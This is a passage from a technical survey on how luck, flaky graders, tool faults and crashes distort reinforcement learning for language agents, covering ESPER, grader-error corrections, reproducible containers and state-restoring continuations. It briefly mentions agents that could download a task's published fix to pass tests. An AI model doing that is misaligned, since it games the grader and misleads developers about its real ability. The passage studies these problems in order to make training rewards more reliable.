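|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives Decision Transformer's best score in Connect Four as 0.2, not 0.80. Decision Transformer performed no better in the game 2048 with all 5 million steps of data than with 5 per cent of them. Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the expected reward of each action, learned the gambling game perfectly because it also used losing runs.

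Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER, which replaces each run's actual reward with the average reward of runs in which the agent behaved similarly.

1. A neural network sorts the runs into clusters. It learns to make the cluster label useful for predicting the agent's actions, but useless for predicting how the environment will respond.
2. A second network estimates the average reward in each cluster.
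3. The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average, instead of the reward that the run actually earned.

In the booking example, an ideal clustering would put careful runs in one cluster, with an average reward of 1, and hasty runs in another, with an average of 0.5. A lucky hasty run would then be labeled 0.5, and a model conditioned on an average reward of 1 would always produce careful runs.

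The clustering must not reveal the environment's luck. If it put successful and failed hasty runs in separate clusters, averaging within each cluster would just return the original rewards. Paster and colleagues trained several versions on the gambling game, and performance was worse when the cluster labels helped predict the environment's response.

### Fine-tuning language agents on successes

Paster and colleagues did not test language agents, but their argument also applies to fine-tuning on a fixed set of successful runs, which is like always setting a return-conditioned policy's target reward to 1. The harm depends on whether developers collect new runs, how they select successes and how often faults occur.

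New runs can correct the bias when the reward is 0 or 1. Each round of imitation multiplies the odds of a careful run over a hasty one by the ratio of their success rates, which is 2 in the booking example. If the developer collects new runs from the updated model after each round, the share of careful runs rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, and approaches 1. If the success rates were 52 and 50 per cent, the model would need about 56 rounds to go from an even split to choosing the better method 90 per cent of the time.

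This works because the first update on an agent's own successes points in the same average direction as REINFORCE without a baseline:

E[R · S] = P(R = 1) · E[S | R = 1]

Training on successes initially moves the model in the right direction. The bias appears when the model keeps training on the same runs until it matches them, including the lucky ones. Developers who have only a fixed collection, such as successful runs from another company's model, cannot correct this bias by collecting new runs from their updated model.

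Keeping only the highest-scoring runs can be worse than keeping every successful run. Suppose a careful booking always scores 0.8, while a hasty one scores 1 when the tool works, which is half the time, and 0 when it does not. The careful method has the higher average, 0.8 compared with 0.5, but if the developer keeps only runs that score 1, every remaining run is hasty. A model trained on those runs would stop trying the careful method, so new rounds of data would not help.

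When faults are rare, selecting successful runs does little to filter out hasty ones. If the tool fails only 2 per cent of the time, hasty runs still make up 49.5 per cent of the successes, so imitating those successes barely changes the agent's behaviour. The harm is small on tasks with one booking, but it grows if the agent has to make many bookings and a single failure ruins the run.

ESPER would be difficult to use with language agents because, like Pan and Schölkopf's method, it needs a reasonably accurate model of how the environment responds. Paster and colleagues also warn that its training is sensitive to settings and that final performance depends on which clusters it happens to find. When developers can label each run's approach, such as whether the agent checked its booking, they could keep the failed runs and directly compare the average success rate of each approach. The comparison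 would be fair only if each approach faced similar tasks and faults.

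## Removing noise from the environment and correcting the reward

Developers can reduce the effect of luck by making the environment more predictable, or by adjusting the rewards to allow for the grader's error rates. But a more predictable environment may reject good solutions or hide the consequences of bad decisions, and the adjusted rewards are accurate only if the grader's errors don't depend on how the agent solved the task.

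### Making the environment repeatable

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains coding agents by connecting an existing scaffold, such as Claude Code or OpenHands, to a reinforcement learning program without changing how the scaffold works. Each run starts in a new container and earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

The container images pin every package a task needs to an exact version. Otherwise, a new release of a library could make a correct solution fail. The images also contain the packages that the tests use, so grading doesn't depend on an outside download. The median grading time was 3.8 seconds with the packaged tools and 2.7 without, but Du and colleagues kept them because they make the rewards reproducible. They also restrict network access during runs, partly to stop agents from downloading the published fix.

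Developers can't run a hotel's booking service in a container, but they can record its responses and replay them, so that the same request always gets the same answer. However, a recording can answer only requests that were made during recording. If the recorded agent searched for hotels by city, a new agent that searches by postcode gets nothing back, and training penalises a search that would have worked on the real service. A simple recording will also keep showing a room as free after the agent has booked it. Archived web pages have the same limits. For example, a link that nobody followed during archiving leads nowhere.

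Containers also need spare memory and time. Anthropic's experiment suggests a moderate memory margin, since tripling the memory limit prevented most crashes, but removing it let wasteful methods succeed. Du and colleagues limit each container's processor and memory use. They also set separate time limits for setup, the agent's work and grading, so a slow setup doesn't take time away from the agent. In 3,699 training runs, the median grading time was 4.1 seconds, but 1 per cent of runs took more than 15 minutes to grade.

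### Screening tasks

Some tasks are too unreliable to keep. Du and colleagues began with 36,884 candidates and cut them to 22,806 using basic rules on validity, variety and complexity. They then checked that each environment could be built and that its grader worked, which left 21,681. In about 2.5 per cent of the tasks they inspected, the grader applied the reference solution itself, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work.

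Finally, Du and colleagues had a separate model attempt each remaining task four times, and kept the 2,699 tasks that it solved one, two or three times. The other 86 per cent had given the same result in all four attempts, and an agent in group-relative training learns nothing from a task that every run solves or every run fails. Training on the screened tasks improved the agent, while training on an equally large random sample of unscreened tasks did not.

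This difficulty filter can also select flaky tasks. Suppose the model always solves a task, but a flaky test rejects correct work 10 per cent of the time. The filter would discard the task as too easy if the test were reliable. With the flaky test, there is a 34 per cent chance that only one to three of the model's four attempts pass, in which case the filter keeps the task.

Running the reference solution several times can catch such tasks. Ding and colleagues required it to pass three times out of three, and an empty solution to fail every time. With network access switched off, 113 of 120 tasks from SWE-bench Pro met both conditions. But three passes are weak evidence that a test is reliable, because a test that wrongly fails 10 per cent of the time will pass all three 73 per cent of the time. Catching it with 95 per cent probability takes 29 executions, or about two minutes at the median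 grading time above, compared with nearly 13 minutes for a typical training run.

### Handling crashed runs

Runs can crash even on screened tasks, so Du and colleagues labelled each run by how it ended and excluded infrastructure failures from both the group comparison and the update. This removed 7.1 per cent of runs with Claude Code, 6.4 per cent with OpenCode (another scaffold) and 2.4 per cent with OpenHands. Runs that reached a limit on turns or tokens kept whatever reward they had earned.

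If crashes occur at random, counting them as failures has the same effect as using a grader that sometimes rejects correct work. Among groups of eight otherwise correct runs, a crash rate of 7.1 per cent would create a false contrast between success and failure in 45 per cent of groups, compared with 18 per cent at a crash rate of 2.4 per cent.

Crashes can distort evaluations too. In one experiment, Du and colleagues tested the same starting model four times, and the success rates differed by up to 2.4 percentage points when crashed runs counted as failures. Without the crashed runs, the rates agreed to within 0.8 points. In another case, the success rate in testing fell from 55.6 to 15.0 per cent, but the labels showed that only 60 of 172 runs had reached the grader. In the rest, the tasks had failed to set up properly.

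Excluding crashed runs from training can hide crashes that the agent caused. Suppose an agent must analyse a large file. Loading the whole file at once crashes the container half the time and otherwise succeeds. Reading it in pieces never crashes and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.7, so reading in pieces is better. If the developer drops the crashed runs, loading the whole file appears to succeed every time, and training favours it. Repeating each crashed run until one finishes has the same effect.

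This risk depends on the type of crash. With OpenCode, most of the excluded runs had failed during setup, before the agent did anything. With Claude Code, most had run out of time, which an agent can cause by choosing slow commands. Dropping those runs removes the penalty for being slow. The average OpenHands run grew from 46.6 to 83.1 turns during training, but dropping runs probably contributed little to that increase because so few were excluded.

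A safer rule would take account of when the crash happened and what else failed at the time.

| Crash | Treatment | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's first action | Drop or repeat the run | Tasks that are hard to set up appear less often |
| During the agent's work, while unrelated runs on the same machine also fail | Drop or repeat the run | The agent may have overloaded the machine |
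| During the agent's work, with no sign of a wider fault | Count it as a failure | Some bad luck remains |
| During grading | Grade the saved work again | A solution that makes the tests hang should count as a failure |

Success rates on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0 to 70.4 per cent with OpenHands, from 62.4 to 68.2 with Claude Code and from 57.2 to 66.6 with OpenCode. Du and colleagues trained once with each scaffold and did not compare ways of handling crashes, so it is unclear how much the cleaner rewards contributed.

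### When a clean grader rejects correct work

Switching off the network makes grading more repeatable, but a correct solution may need a package that the container lacks. Ding and colleagues tested this with solutions from SWE-bench Pro that had passed the official grading. They graded each one twice, once with its packages available and once with the benchmark's offline option.

The offline option rejected none of the 281 solutions that could be evaluated. The two set-ups were identical for 222 of these, so only the other 59, all written in the programming language Go, tested the option. If those 59 solutions were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rejection rate would be 4.95 per cent. Many came from the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger. A follow-up on more Go tasks was inconclusive because a reference solution failed one of its own control runs.

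Ding and colleagues also examined 11 tasks in which the reference solution changes the version of a Go package. They picked these tasks because a conflict was likely. With the offline option, even the reference solution failed on 8 of them. It passed on all 11 with a store of packages built from its dependencies. The store was modelled on one in LEGO-RL's tools.

The store caused a different error. It made 6 of 15 other previously passing solutions fail in all three runs. These six came from four models, and all passed once the researchers added the packages they needed. On one task, three models had each chosen a library version that the reference solution did not use.

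The 15 tasks were selected deliberately, so the figure of 6 in 15 does not estimate how often this happens. On five tasks of the same type in the random samples, the store rejected nothing. Still, the cases show that testing a grader with only the reference solution is not enough. Developers can also test it with correct solutions from several models and add the packages those solutions need. They should still block later versions of the project under repair, which may contain the fix.

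### Correcting the reward for grading errors

If developers can't repair the grader, they may still know how often it is wrong. Suppose it passes 10 per cent of failed runs (ρ⁺ = 0.1) and fails 20 per cent of successful ones (ρ⁻ = 0.2). Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) = (r − 0.1) / 0.7

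A pass then counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. Averaged over the grader's errors, each run gets the reward it deserves:

Successful run: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1

Failed run: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0

Dividing by 0.7 multiplies the variance of the grader's noise by 1/0.49, or about 2, which raises it from 0.16 to 0.33 for a successful run. The average difference in reward between successful and failed runs also grows, from 0.7 to 1, so the signal is no clearer relative to the noise. The correction doesn't identify which runs the grader got wrong.

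The correction does restore the size of the update. As the first section explained, random grading errors multiply the average update by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is 0.7 here. After the group mean is subtracted, the correction simply divides every advantage by 0.7, so a larger learning rate could have nearly the same effect.

The size still matters when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it often does. Grading errors shrink the part of the update that comes from the reward but not the penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its model of training, the agent then settles at a lower success rate than it would with a perfect grader.

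GRPO complicates this by dividing by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which includes the grader's noise. In large groups, the update shrinks by

(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × (standard deviation of true rewards) / (standard deviation of observed rewards)

With the same error rates, the sizes of the updates relative to those with a perfect grader are as follows.

| True success rate | Group mean subtracted | GRPO |
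|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.17 |

GRPO loses the most on tasks that the agent has nearly mastered. On these tasks, almost all the true rewards are 1, but the grader's errors still make the observed rewards vary.

Replacing r with r̂ doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels the 0.1 and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.7. El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part expected from grading errors. If half the runs truly succeed, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505, of which 0.255 comes from grading errors and the remaining 0.25 is the true variance. In a small group the variance estimate can be negative, so they set a minimum.

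Cai and colleagues also propose a second method, which needs only the false-fail rate. It multiplies the score by 0.2 after a pass and by −0.8 after a fail. The multiplier averages zero for truly successful runs and −0.7 for truly failed ones, so the agent learns by moving away from wrong answers. The average update is again 0.7 times the correct one.

These multipliers are the observed reward minus 0.8, a constant baseline. By the proof in the first section, any other constant would give the same average update. An error in the estimated false-fail rate therefore affects only the variance, which helps explain why the method still worked well in tests when the estimates were wrong.

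### How well the corrections work

El Mansouri and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems and randomly reversed some of the rewards. The table shows accuracy with a false-pass rate of 0.1 and a false-fail rate of 0.2. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and MATH contains harder ones. They trained all these models with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and benchmark | Perfect grader | Uncorrected | Corrected |
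|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

The correction improved every model's score, by 0.7 to 11.2 percentage points. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected rewards than with a perfect grader. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may improve generalisation, but chance could also explain the result.

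Another of their experiments suggests how large chance differences can be. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, using another language model as the grader. Accuracy was 76.5 per cent without correction, 72.8 per cent when r̂ replaced r, and 79.1 per cent when the standard deviation was adjusted as well. By the paper's own argument, replacing r with r̂ leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the first two results should match. The paper presents the 3.7-point drop between them as evidence that the standard deviation adjustment is necessary, but the drop probably reflects run-to-run variation or some detail of the implementation. Several of the reported gains are smaller than 3.7 points.

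On programming problems whose grader passed 53 per cent of wrong solutions, the correction raised accuracy from 9.0 to 10.5 per cent for one model and from 8.55 to 8.68 per cent for another.

Cai and colleagues tested their second method with a real rule-based grader for mathematical answers, which sometimes rejects correct answers in an unusual format. To estimate the false-fail rate during training, they had a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. These are the average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

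| Model | Before training | Rule-based grader | Rejected answers rechecked | Rechecked and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The corrected method beat the plain rule-based grader by 1.4 to 2.4 points for all four models, which is more consistent than the results above. However, the corrected version also skips GRPO's usual normalisation, because that would cancel the correction, so some of the gain may come from skipping it.

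Under the threshold in *Rate or Fate?*, ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ < 1, a grader that passes 40 per cent of correct solutions and 30 per cent of incorrect ones would still be good enough, given enough training. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python code, accuracy rose when the sum was below 1 and fell when it was above 1.

The same analysis predicts that noise slows the last stage of learning the most. With a perfect grader, the remaining error rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of training steps. If the grader ever rejects correct work, the error rate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps. This prediction agrees with the bottom row of the GRPO table above.

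The paper also claims that noise affects the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues' result differs because their training has a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model. A limited training budget also lowers the accuracy an agent reaches. The threshold also doesn't account for which kind of grading error is more common. From the same code experiments, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, although ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ was 0.7 in both cases. With a clean grader, the score was 20.8.

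### What the corrections assume

In all these experiments, the model wrote one response to each problem and used no tools. The corrections also apply only to grading errors. In the booking example, a hasty run that happened to find the tool working did book the room, so its reward of 1 has no error to correct, even though the success was luck.

The formula for r̂ requires accurate error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated theirs from 1,494 examples, half of them correct answers that they had altered to be wrong. They calculated that this could make the size of the correction wrong by roughly a fifth. An agent's real mistakes may also be harder to spot than altered numbers. The rates can also change as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi cite one grader that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a strong one.

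The other main assumption is that the grader rejects every correct solution with the same probability. Ding and colleagues' store of packages violates this. With it, the grader always accepts a correct solution that uses the same package versions as the reference, and always rejects one that needs a missing version. Suppose 60 per cent of correct solutions use the reference's versions, the other 40 per cent need a missing version, and the grader never passes an incorrect solution. The average false-fail rate is then 0.4, so the correction divides each reward by 0.6.

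| Correct solution | True reward | Observed reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same package versions | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Missing package version | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average corrected reward is 1, as it should be, but both individual rewards are wrong. The correction has widened the gap between the rewards for two equally good solutions, so the agent learns more quickly to copy the reference solution's choice of packages.

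Milder violations may do less harm. Cai and colleagues tested a grader that rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others, and accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers. Training without correction lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, while the two corrected methods raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent. But even in the worst format, this grader accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones. The store of packages always rejects the correct solutions it misjudges, so no fixed correction can restore their reward.

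### Keeping some faults in training

Developers have good reason to remove grading errors, because an agent can do nothing useful about them. Tool faults are different because deployed agents will encounter timeouts and outages and need practice handling them.

If the booking tool always worked during training, the careful and hasty methods would both earn a reward of 1, so training would favor neither. With a time limit or a penalty for each call, the agent would learn to be hasty. It would then succeed on only half of its bookings in deployment if the tool failed half the time. Dropping every training run in which the tool failed would cause the same problem, because the careful method does better only in those runs. A crash label should therefore cover failures of the training system and exclude ordinary tool errors that the agent could have handled.

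Real faults may be too rare to learn from efficiently. Suppose a group has eight booking runs, each run is equally likely to be careful or hasty, and the tool fails independently in each. The agent learns something from the group only if at least one hasty run fails.

| Tool failure rate | Groups with a useful contrast |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 90% |

Adding artificial faults can speed up learning, but too many would make the agent overcautious. If checking a booking reduces the reward by 0.05, the check is worthwhile only when the tool fails more than 5 per cent of the time. An agent trained with a 10 per cent failure rate would learn to check every booking and earn 0.95, but if the real tool fails 2 per cent of the time, skipping the check would earn 0.98. Developers could start with frequent faults and reduce them to a realistic rate later in training.

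General training may improve recovery only slightly. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands experiment, the share of runs in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6 to 98.1 per cent. Among runs in which a command failed, the share that still solved the task rose only from 63.9 to 66.8 per cent. The experiment did not include training with added faults, so it doesn't show whether more practice with them would have helped.

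Another advantage of artificial faults over real ones is that the developer controls when they happen. A simulator can record each fault and repeat it, so several runs of the same task happen under the same conditions.

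## Resampling the grader, the environment and the rest of the run

Some luck remains even in a clean environment, but developers can average it out by repeating part of the work. They can grade the same result again, replay the same actions with new responses from the tools, or save the state partway through a run and let the agent continue from there several times.

| Repetition | What stays the same | What averages out |
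|---|---|---|
| Grade again | The agent's finished work | Random grading errors |
| Replay the recorded actions | The agent's actions | Tool faults, delays and grading errors |
| Continue from a saved state | Everything up to that state | All later chance, including the model's own choices |

Suppose an agent hastily sends a single booking request, which succeeds because the tool happens to be working. Grading the run again would not change the score, because the room is booked. If the request were replayed with newly sampled tool faults, it would succeed only half the time, which shows that the run was lucky.

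Replaying recorded actions is unfair to an agent that reacts to what it sees. When the tool works, a careful agent requests a booking, checks that it exists and reports that the job is done. If the tool fails during a replay of that run, the check finds no booking, but the recording contains no second attempt, so the replay fails. The careful method would then appear to succeed half the time, like the hasty one. To judge such an agent fairly, developers have to let the model choose its later actions again.

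### Grading the same work again

If a grader is wrong with probability e, independently each time, the majority of three gradings is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

When e is 0.1, this gives the earlier figure of 2.8 per cent. A majority of five gradings is wrong 0.9 per cent of the time. In a group of eight correct runs, the chance of a false contrast falls from 57 per cent with one grading to 20 per cent with three and 7 per cent with five.

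Developers can skip the third grading when the first two agree, so a majority vote of three takes 2.18 gradings on average. This adds little time for coding agents such as those Du and colleagues trained, where grading typically took about 4 seconds and a run nearly 13 minutes. But voting helps only if the grader is right more often than not. If a flaky test rejects correct work 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three rejects it 65 per cent of the time.

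Software developers often use a more lenient rule, rerunning a failed test several times and accepting a single pass. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) describes this as the most common way to deal with flaky failures and warns that it can hide real bugs. The table compares the rules for a grader that makes each kind of error 10 per cent of the time. The last column is J, the factor by which grading errors shrink the average update.

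| Rule | Correct work rejected | Wrong work accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Any pass in three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.73 |

Accepting any pass gives a weaker signal than grading once and rewards code that works only some of the time. A program with a timing bug that passes its tests in 30 per cent of executions would earn a reward 66 per cent of the time under this rule, and 22 per cent under a majority vote.

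Regrading works less well when errors share a lasting cause. Suppose half of the grader's 10 per cent error rate comes from network outages that last through all three gradings. A majority of three is then wrong 5.8 per cent of the time instead of 2.8, and no number of immediate repeats can bring the rate below 5 per cent.

Flaky software tests often share a cause of failure. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, analysed 10,000 executions of the test suites of 24 Java projects. Of the 810 flaky tests, 75 per cent belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same executions, averaging 13.5 tests each. The main causes were network problems and unstable external dependencies. The machine rebooted between executions, so the data do not show whether a second attempt a minute later would also have failed.

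When test failures cluster, a correct solution is less likely to fail at least one test. In the earlier example, 200 independent tests that each failed once in a thousand executions gave an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure. If those tests failed in groups of ten, the chance would be about 2 per cent. But if the shared cause persists, grading again immediately is also less likely to correct the error. Developers can make the gradings more independent by waiting between them or using another machine. The Django patches that Ding and colleagues graded passed every time on one machine and failed every time on another, so a disagreement between machines is a reason to inspect the grader before taking a vote.

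### Repeating whole runs under new schedules

To estimate how often an agent succeeds on a task, developers can draw K environment schedules and run the agent M times under each. Let s be the schedule's effect on the reward and e everything else, so that Var(s) and Var(e) are the earlier variances between and within schedules. All M runs under one schedule share the same s, so the overall mean contains only K independent values of s but KM independent values of e. Its variance is therefore

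Var(mean) = Var(s)/K + Var(e)/(KM)

In the booking example, Var(s) is 0.0625 and Var(e) is 0.125. Eight runs give the following results.

| Schedules (K) | Runs per schedule (M) | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.078 | 0.28 |

With the number of runs fixed, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as K grows. If new schedules require no extra resources, using a new one for every run gives the best estimate of average success. Under a single schedule, even a million runs would leave a variance of 0.0625, because they would all share the same tool state.

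Comparing two actions is a different problem, since giving both the same schedule can cancel some of their shared luck (see the next section).

### Continuing from a saved state

Repeating whole runs shows how well the policy performs on average, but not which decision mattered. To test one decision, developers can restore the state just before it and try each alternative several times, letting the agent finish the task each time. The difference in the alternatives' success rates estimates the difference in their expected rewards.

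The saved state has to include the conversation, the files and the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why files and memory must be restored together. Restoring only the files leaves a running program with file contents in memory that no longer exist, while restoring only the memory leaves it working with files that have changed since the state was saved.

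The comparison also needs a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action at the same point and the rest of the run is resampled. Suppose a hasty booking run fails, a developer restores the state from before the agent chose its method, and the careful method then succeeds. The reward rises from 0 to 1, but switching methods accounts for only 0.5 of that. If the tool's state is redrawn, the hasty method would also succeed half the time when rerun, so the other 0.5 comes from having picked an unlucky run.

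*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this control into a benchmark that tests whether one model can repair another's failed run. The repairing model picks a step and a replacement action. The software restores a simulated back office to the moment before that step, checks that every earlier tool response is identical, and lets the original agent continue five times from the replacement. The score is the success rate of these continuations minus the success rate of five continuations from the original action.

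When Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at a random step in each of 62 failed runs, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded, although this corrected nothing. After they subtracted the placebo, the score was −0.6 points, close to the true effect of zero. The best of the 13 repairing models, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8 per cent and a score of 51.3 points. Subtracting the placebo lowered the 13 models' results by only 2 to 12 points, because the models mostly picked steps from which the agent seldom recovered by itself.

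The placebo has to start from the same step as the replacement, since the chance of recovery changes during a run. In one example, the original action led to success in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. (Five continuations are too few to rule out chance as the reason for these differences.)

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses continuations to find the step that caused a failure. Its software draws a new action at one step from the same model, continues the run many times, and compares the results with the original failure. This also redraws every later action, so harmless early steps can look responsible. Suppose the booking agent begins by sorting hotels by price or distance, which has no effect on success. Redrawing that choice in a failed run also redraws the method and the tool's state, so 75 per cent of the continuations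 succeed.

Shah attributes a failure to the latest step at which redrawing the action still makes a statistically significant difference. This works when the tools are predictable, but a random fault could lead to the wrong step being chosen. In the failed hasty run, sending the same request again would succeed half the time, so the rule would pick out the request instead of the choice of method. A placebo would show no difference for either the sorting or the request, since repeating the original action works as well as redrawing it.

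Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. To handle these, Shah averages each step's effect over different combinations of the other steps, some fixed and some redrawn. This average is called the Shapley value. In a simulated failure that needed mistakes at two of three steps, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the effect and the third step almost none. The total was 0.909, and the exact value was 0.91. Shah tested accuracy only on simulations where he knew the right answer, and his demonstrations use simulated tools.

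### Continuations in training

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses continuations to give extra credit to important decisions. In its method, PROVER, a language model compares successful and failed runs of a task and picks a short segment of a successful run that may have decided the outcome. The agent then continues eight times from the state before the segment and eight times from the state after it. If the agent succeeds more often from the later state, training adds the difference in success rate to the advantage of the segment's actions.

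With a 4-billion-parameter model, PROVER averaged 64.4 per cent across ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task, compared with 60.1 per cent for GRPO. Giving GRPO a matching number of extra whole runs did not help (59.8 per cent), and neither did testing random segments (59.7 per cent). Extra runs were therefore more useful for testing well-chosen decisions than for enlarging the groups. The reported margins of error reflect repeated evaluations, not variation between training runs.

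PROVER assumes that the same actions always lead to the same state, and a random tool would break this assumption. In the booking example, the expected reward is 0.75 before the choice of method and 1 after a hasty request that happened to work. PROVER would estimate the advantage of the hasty choice as +0.25 instead of the true −0.25, because the difference between the two states includes the environment's luck term, B, as well as the skill term, A. More continuations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. To remove the luck, developers would have to return to the earlier state and repeat the hasty request with new tool faults. The average reward would then be 0.5, which gives the correct difference of −0.25.

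Using only positive estimates also credits some segments because of noise. If the agent succeeds half the time from both the state before a segment and the state after it, the segment has no effect, but its estimate is still positive 40 per cent of the time.

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose up to four steps from each run of a coding agent, mainly ones where the model was uncertain and the action changed something. At each step, they restore the state, sample a different action and let the agent finish the run once. The original action's advantage is the original run's reward minus the new run's reward.

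In the booking example, a lucky hasty run would get an advantage of 0, because the careful alternative also succeeds. With the group average as the baseline, it would get +0.25. Averaged over the tool's states, the advantage is +0.5 for careful runs and −0.5 for hasty runs, which is the full difference between the methods. Li and colleagues don't need a placebo to correct for choosing unlucky runs, because they use both successful and failed runs.

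They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for about 40 hours on eight GPUs, and it solved 41.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. A model trained with ordinary GRPO for the same time on the same hardware solved 36.7 per cent, although it completed 37,824 runs and the first model completed only 24,000. Both percentages are averages over three training runs.

### When the replay is imperfect

Li and colleagues kept only tasks whose reference solution gave the same test results three times, and they recorded network responses to replay later. To test the effect of less reliable replay, they then replaced the outputs of some replayed steps with outputs drawn from earlier reruns. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified after shorter training.

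| Replayed steps with altered outputs | One alternative per step | Two alternatives per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

Using two alternatives instead of one recovered 0.4 points at the lower noise level and 0.6 at the higher one. But it also gained 0.4 points when no noise was added, so there is little evidence that averaging helped with replay errors in particular. Each figure comes from one training run, and in the longer experiments the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 to 0.8 points.

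Averaging cannot remove a systematic shift, as Li and colleagues warn. Suppose restoring a sandbox always logs the booking agent out. Every continuation then starts logged out, unlike the original run, so the alternative action looks worse however many times the agent tries it. A placebo helps because it puts the original action through the same restoration. If logging out lowers the success rates of both actions equally, subtracting one rate from the other cancels the shift. But some of the error remains if the careful method needs the login more than the hasty one.

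### Costs and limits

Testing every decision would take far too many continuations. In a 50-step run, a continuation covers half the run on average, so trying two actions eight times each at every step would take as many steps as 400 full runs. Even then, if the agent succeeds about half the time, the estimated difference in success rate between two actions would have a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the test could reveal a disastrous choice but not a slightly better one.

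Saving and restoring the environment also takes time. The simplest method is to copy the files, restart the agent and repeat all its earlier actions, which took 14.2 seconds per restoration in tests by Dong and colleagues. Copying the files took only 4 per cent of that time. They also measured faster systems on coding tasks.

| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
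| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |

DeltaBox, the paper's own system, is faster because it records only what has changed since the last save. A typical step changed about 12 per cent of the program's memory and 0.005 per cent of its files. When the fast copy is no longer in memory, restoring a save takes about 9 milliseconds.

The overhead of saving, restoring and replaying can determine whether continuations are worthwhile. In a smaller experiment with equal computing time, Li and colleagues' method beat GRPO by 2.8 points. The lead fell to 1.4 points when they doubled the overhead, and disappeared when they raised it to four times the original.

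Repeating whole runs avoids saving states, but each run needs a fresh sandbox. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that some types of sandbox took up to 110 times as long to start as others. For runs of 150 actions, the total time excluding the model ranged from 23.4 to 42.5 seconds, a difference of 5,316 machine-hours per million runs. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the type that started fastest in their tests.

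Restoring a sandbox does not undo effects outside it. If the booking agent pays for a room or emails a guest, every continuation may do so again. The first continuation could also book the last room, causing the others to fail. Developers therefore need simulated services or test accounts that they can reset. On live websites, they can start new runs but cannot return to the moment before a particular decision.

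### Where to spend repeats

The best number of repeats depends on how much each kind costs and how much noise it removes. Suppose each run costs C and has variance V₁ from everything except grading, while each grading costs c and adds variance V₂. For a fixed budget, the most precise average comes from grading each run about

√((C / c) × (V₂ / V₁))

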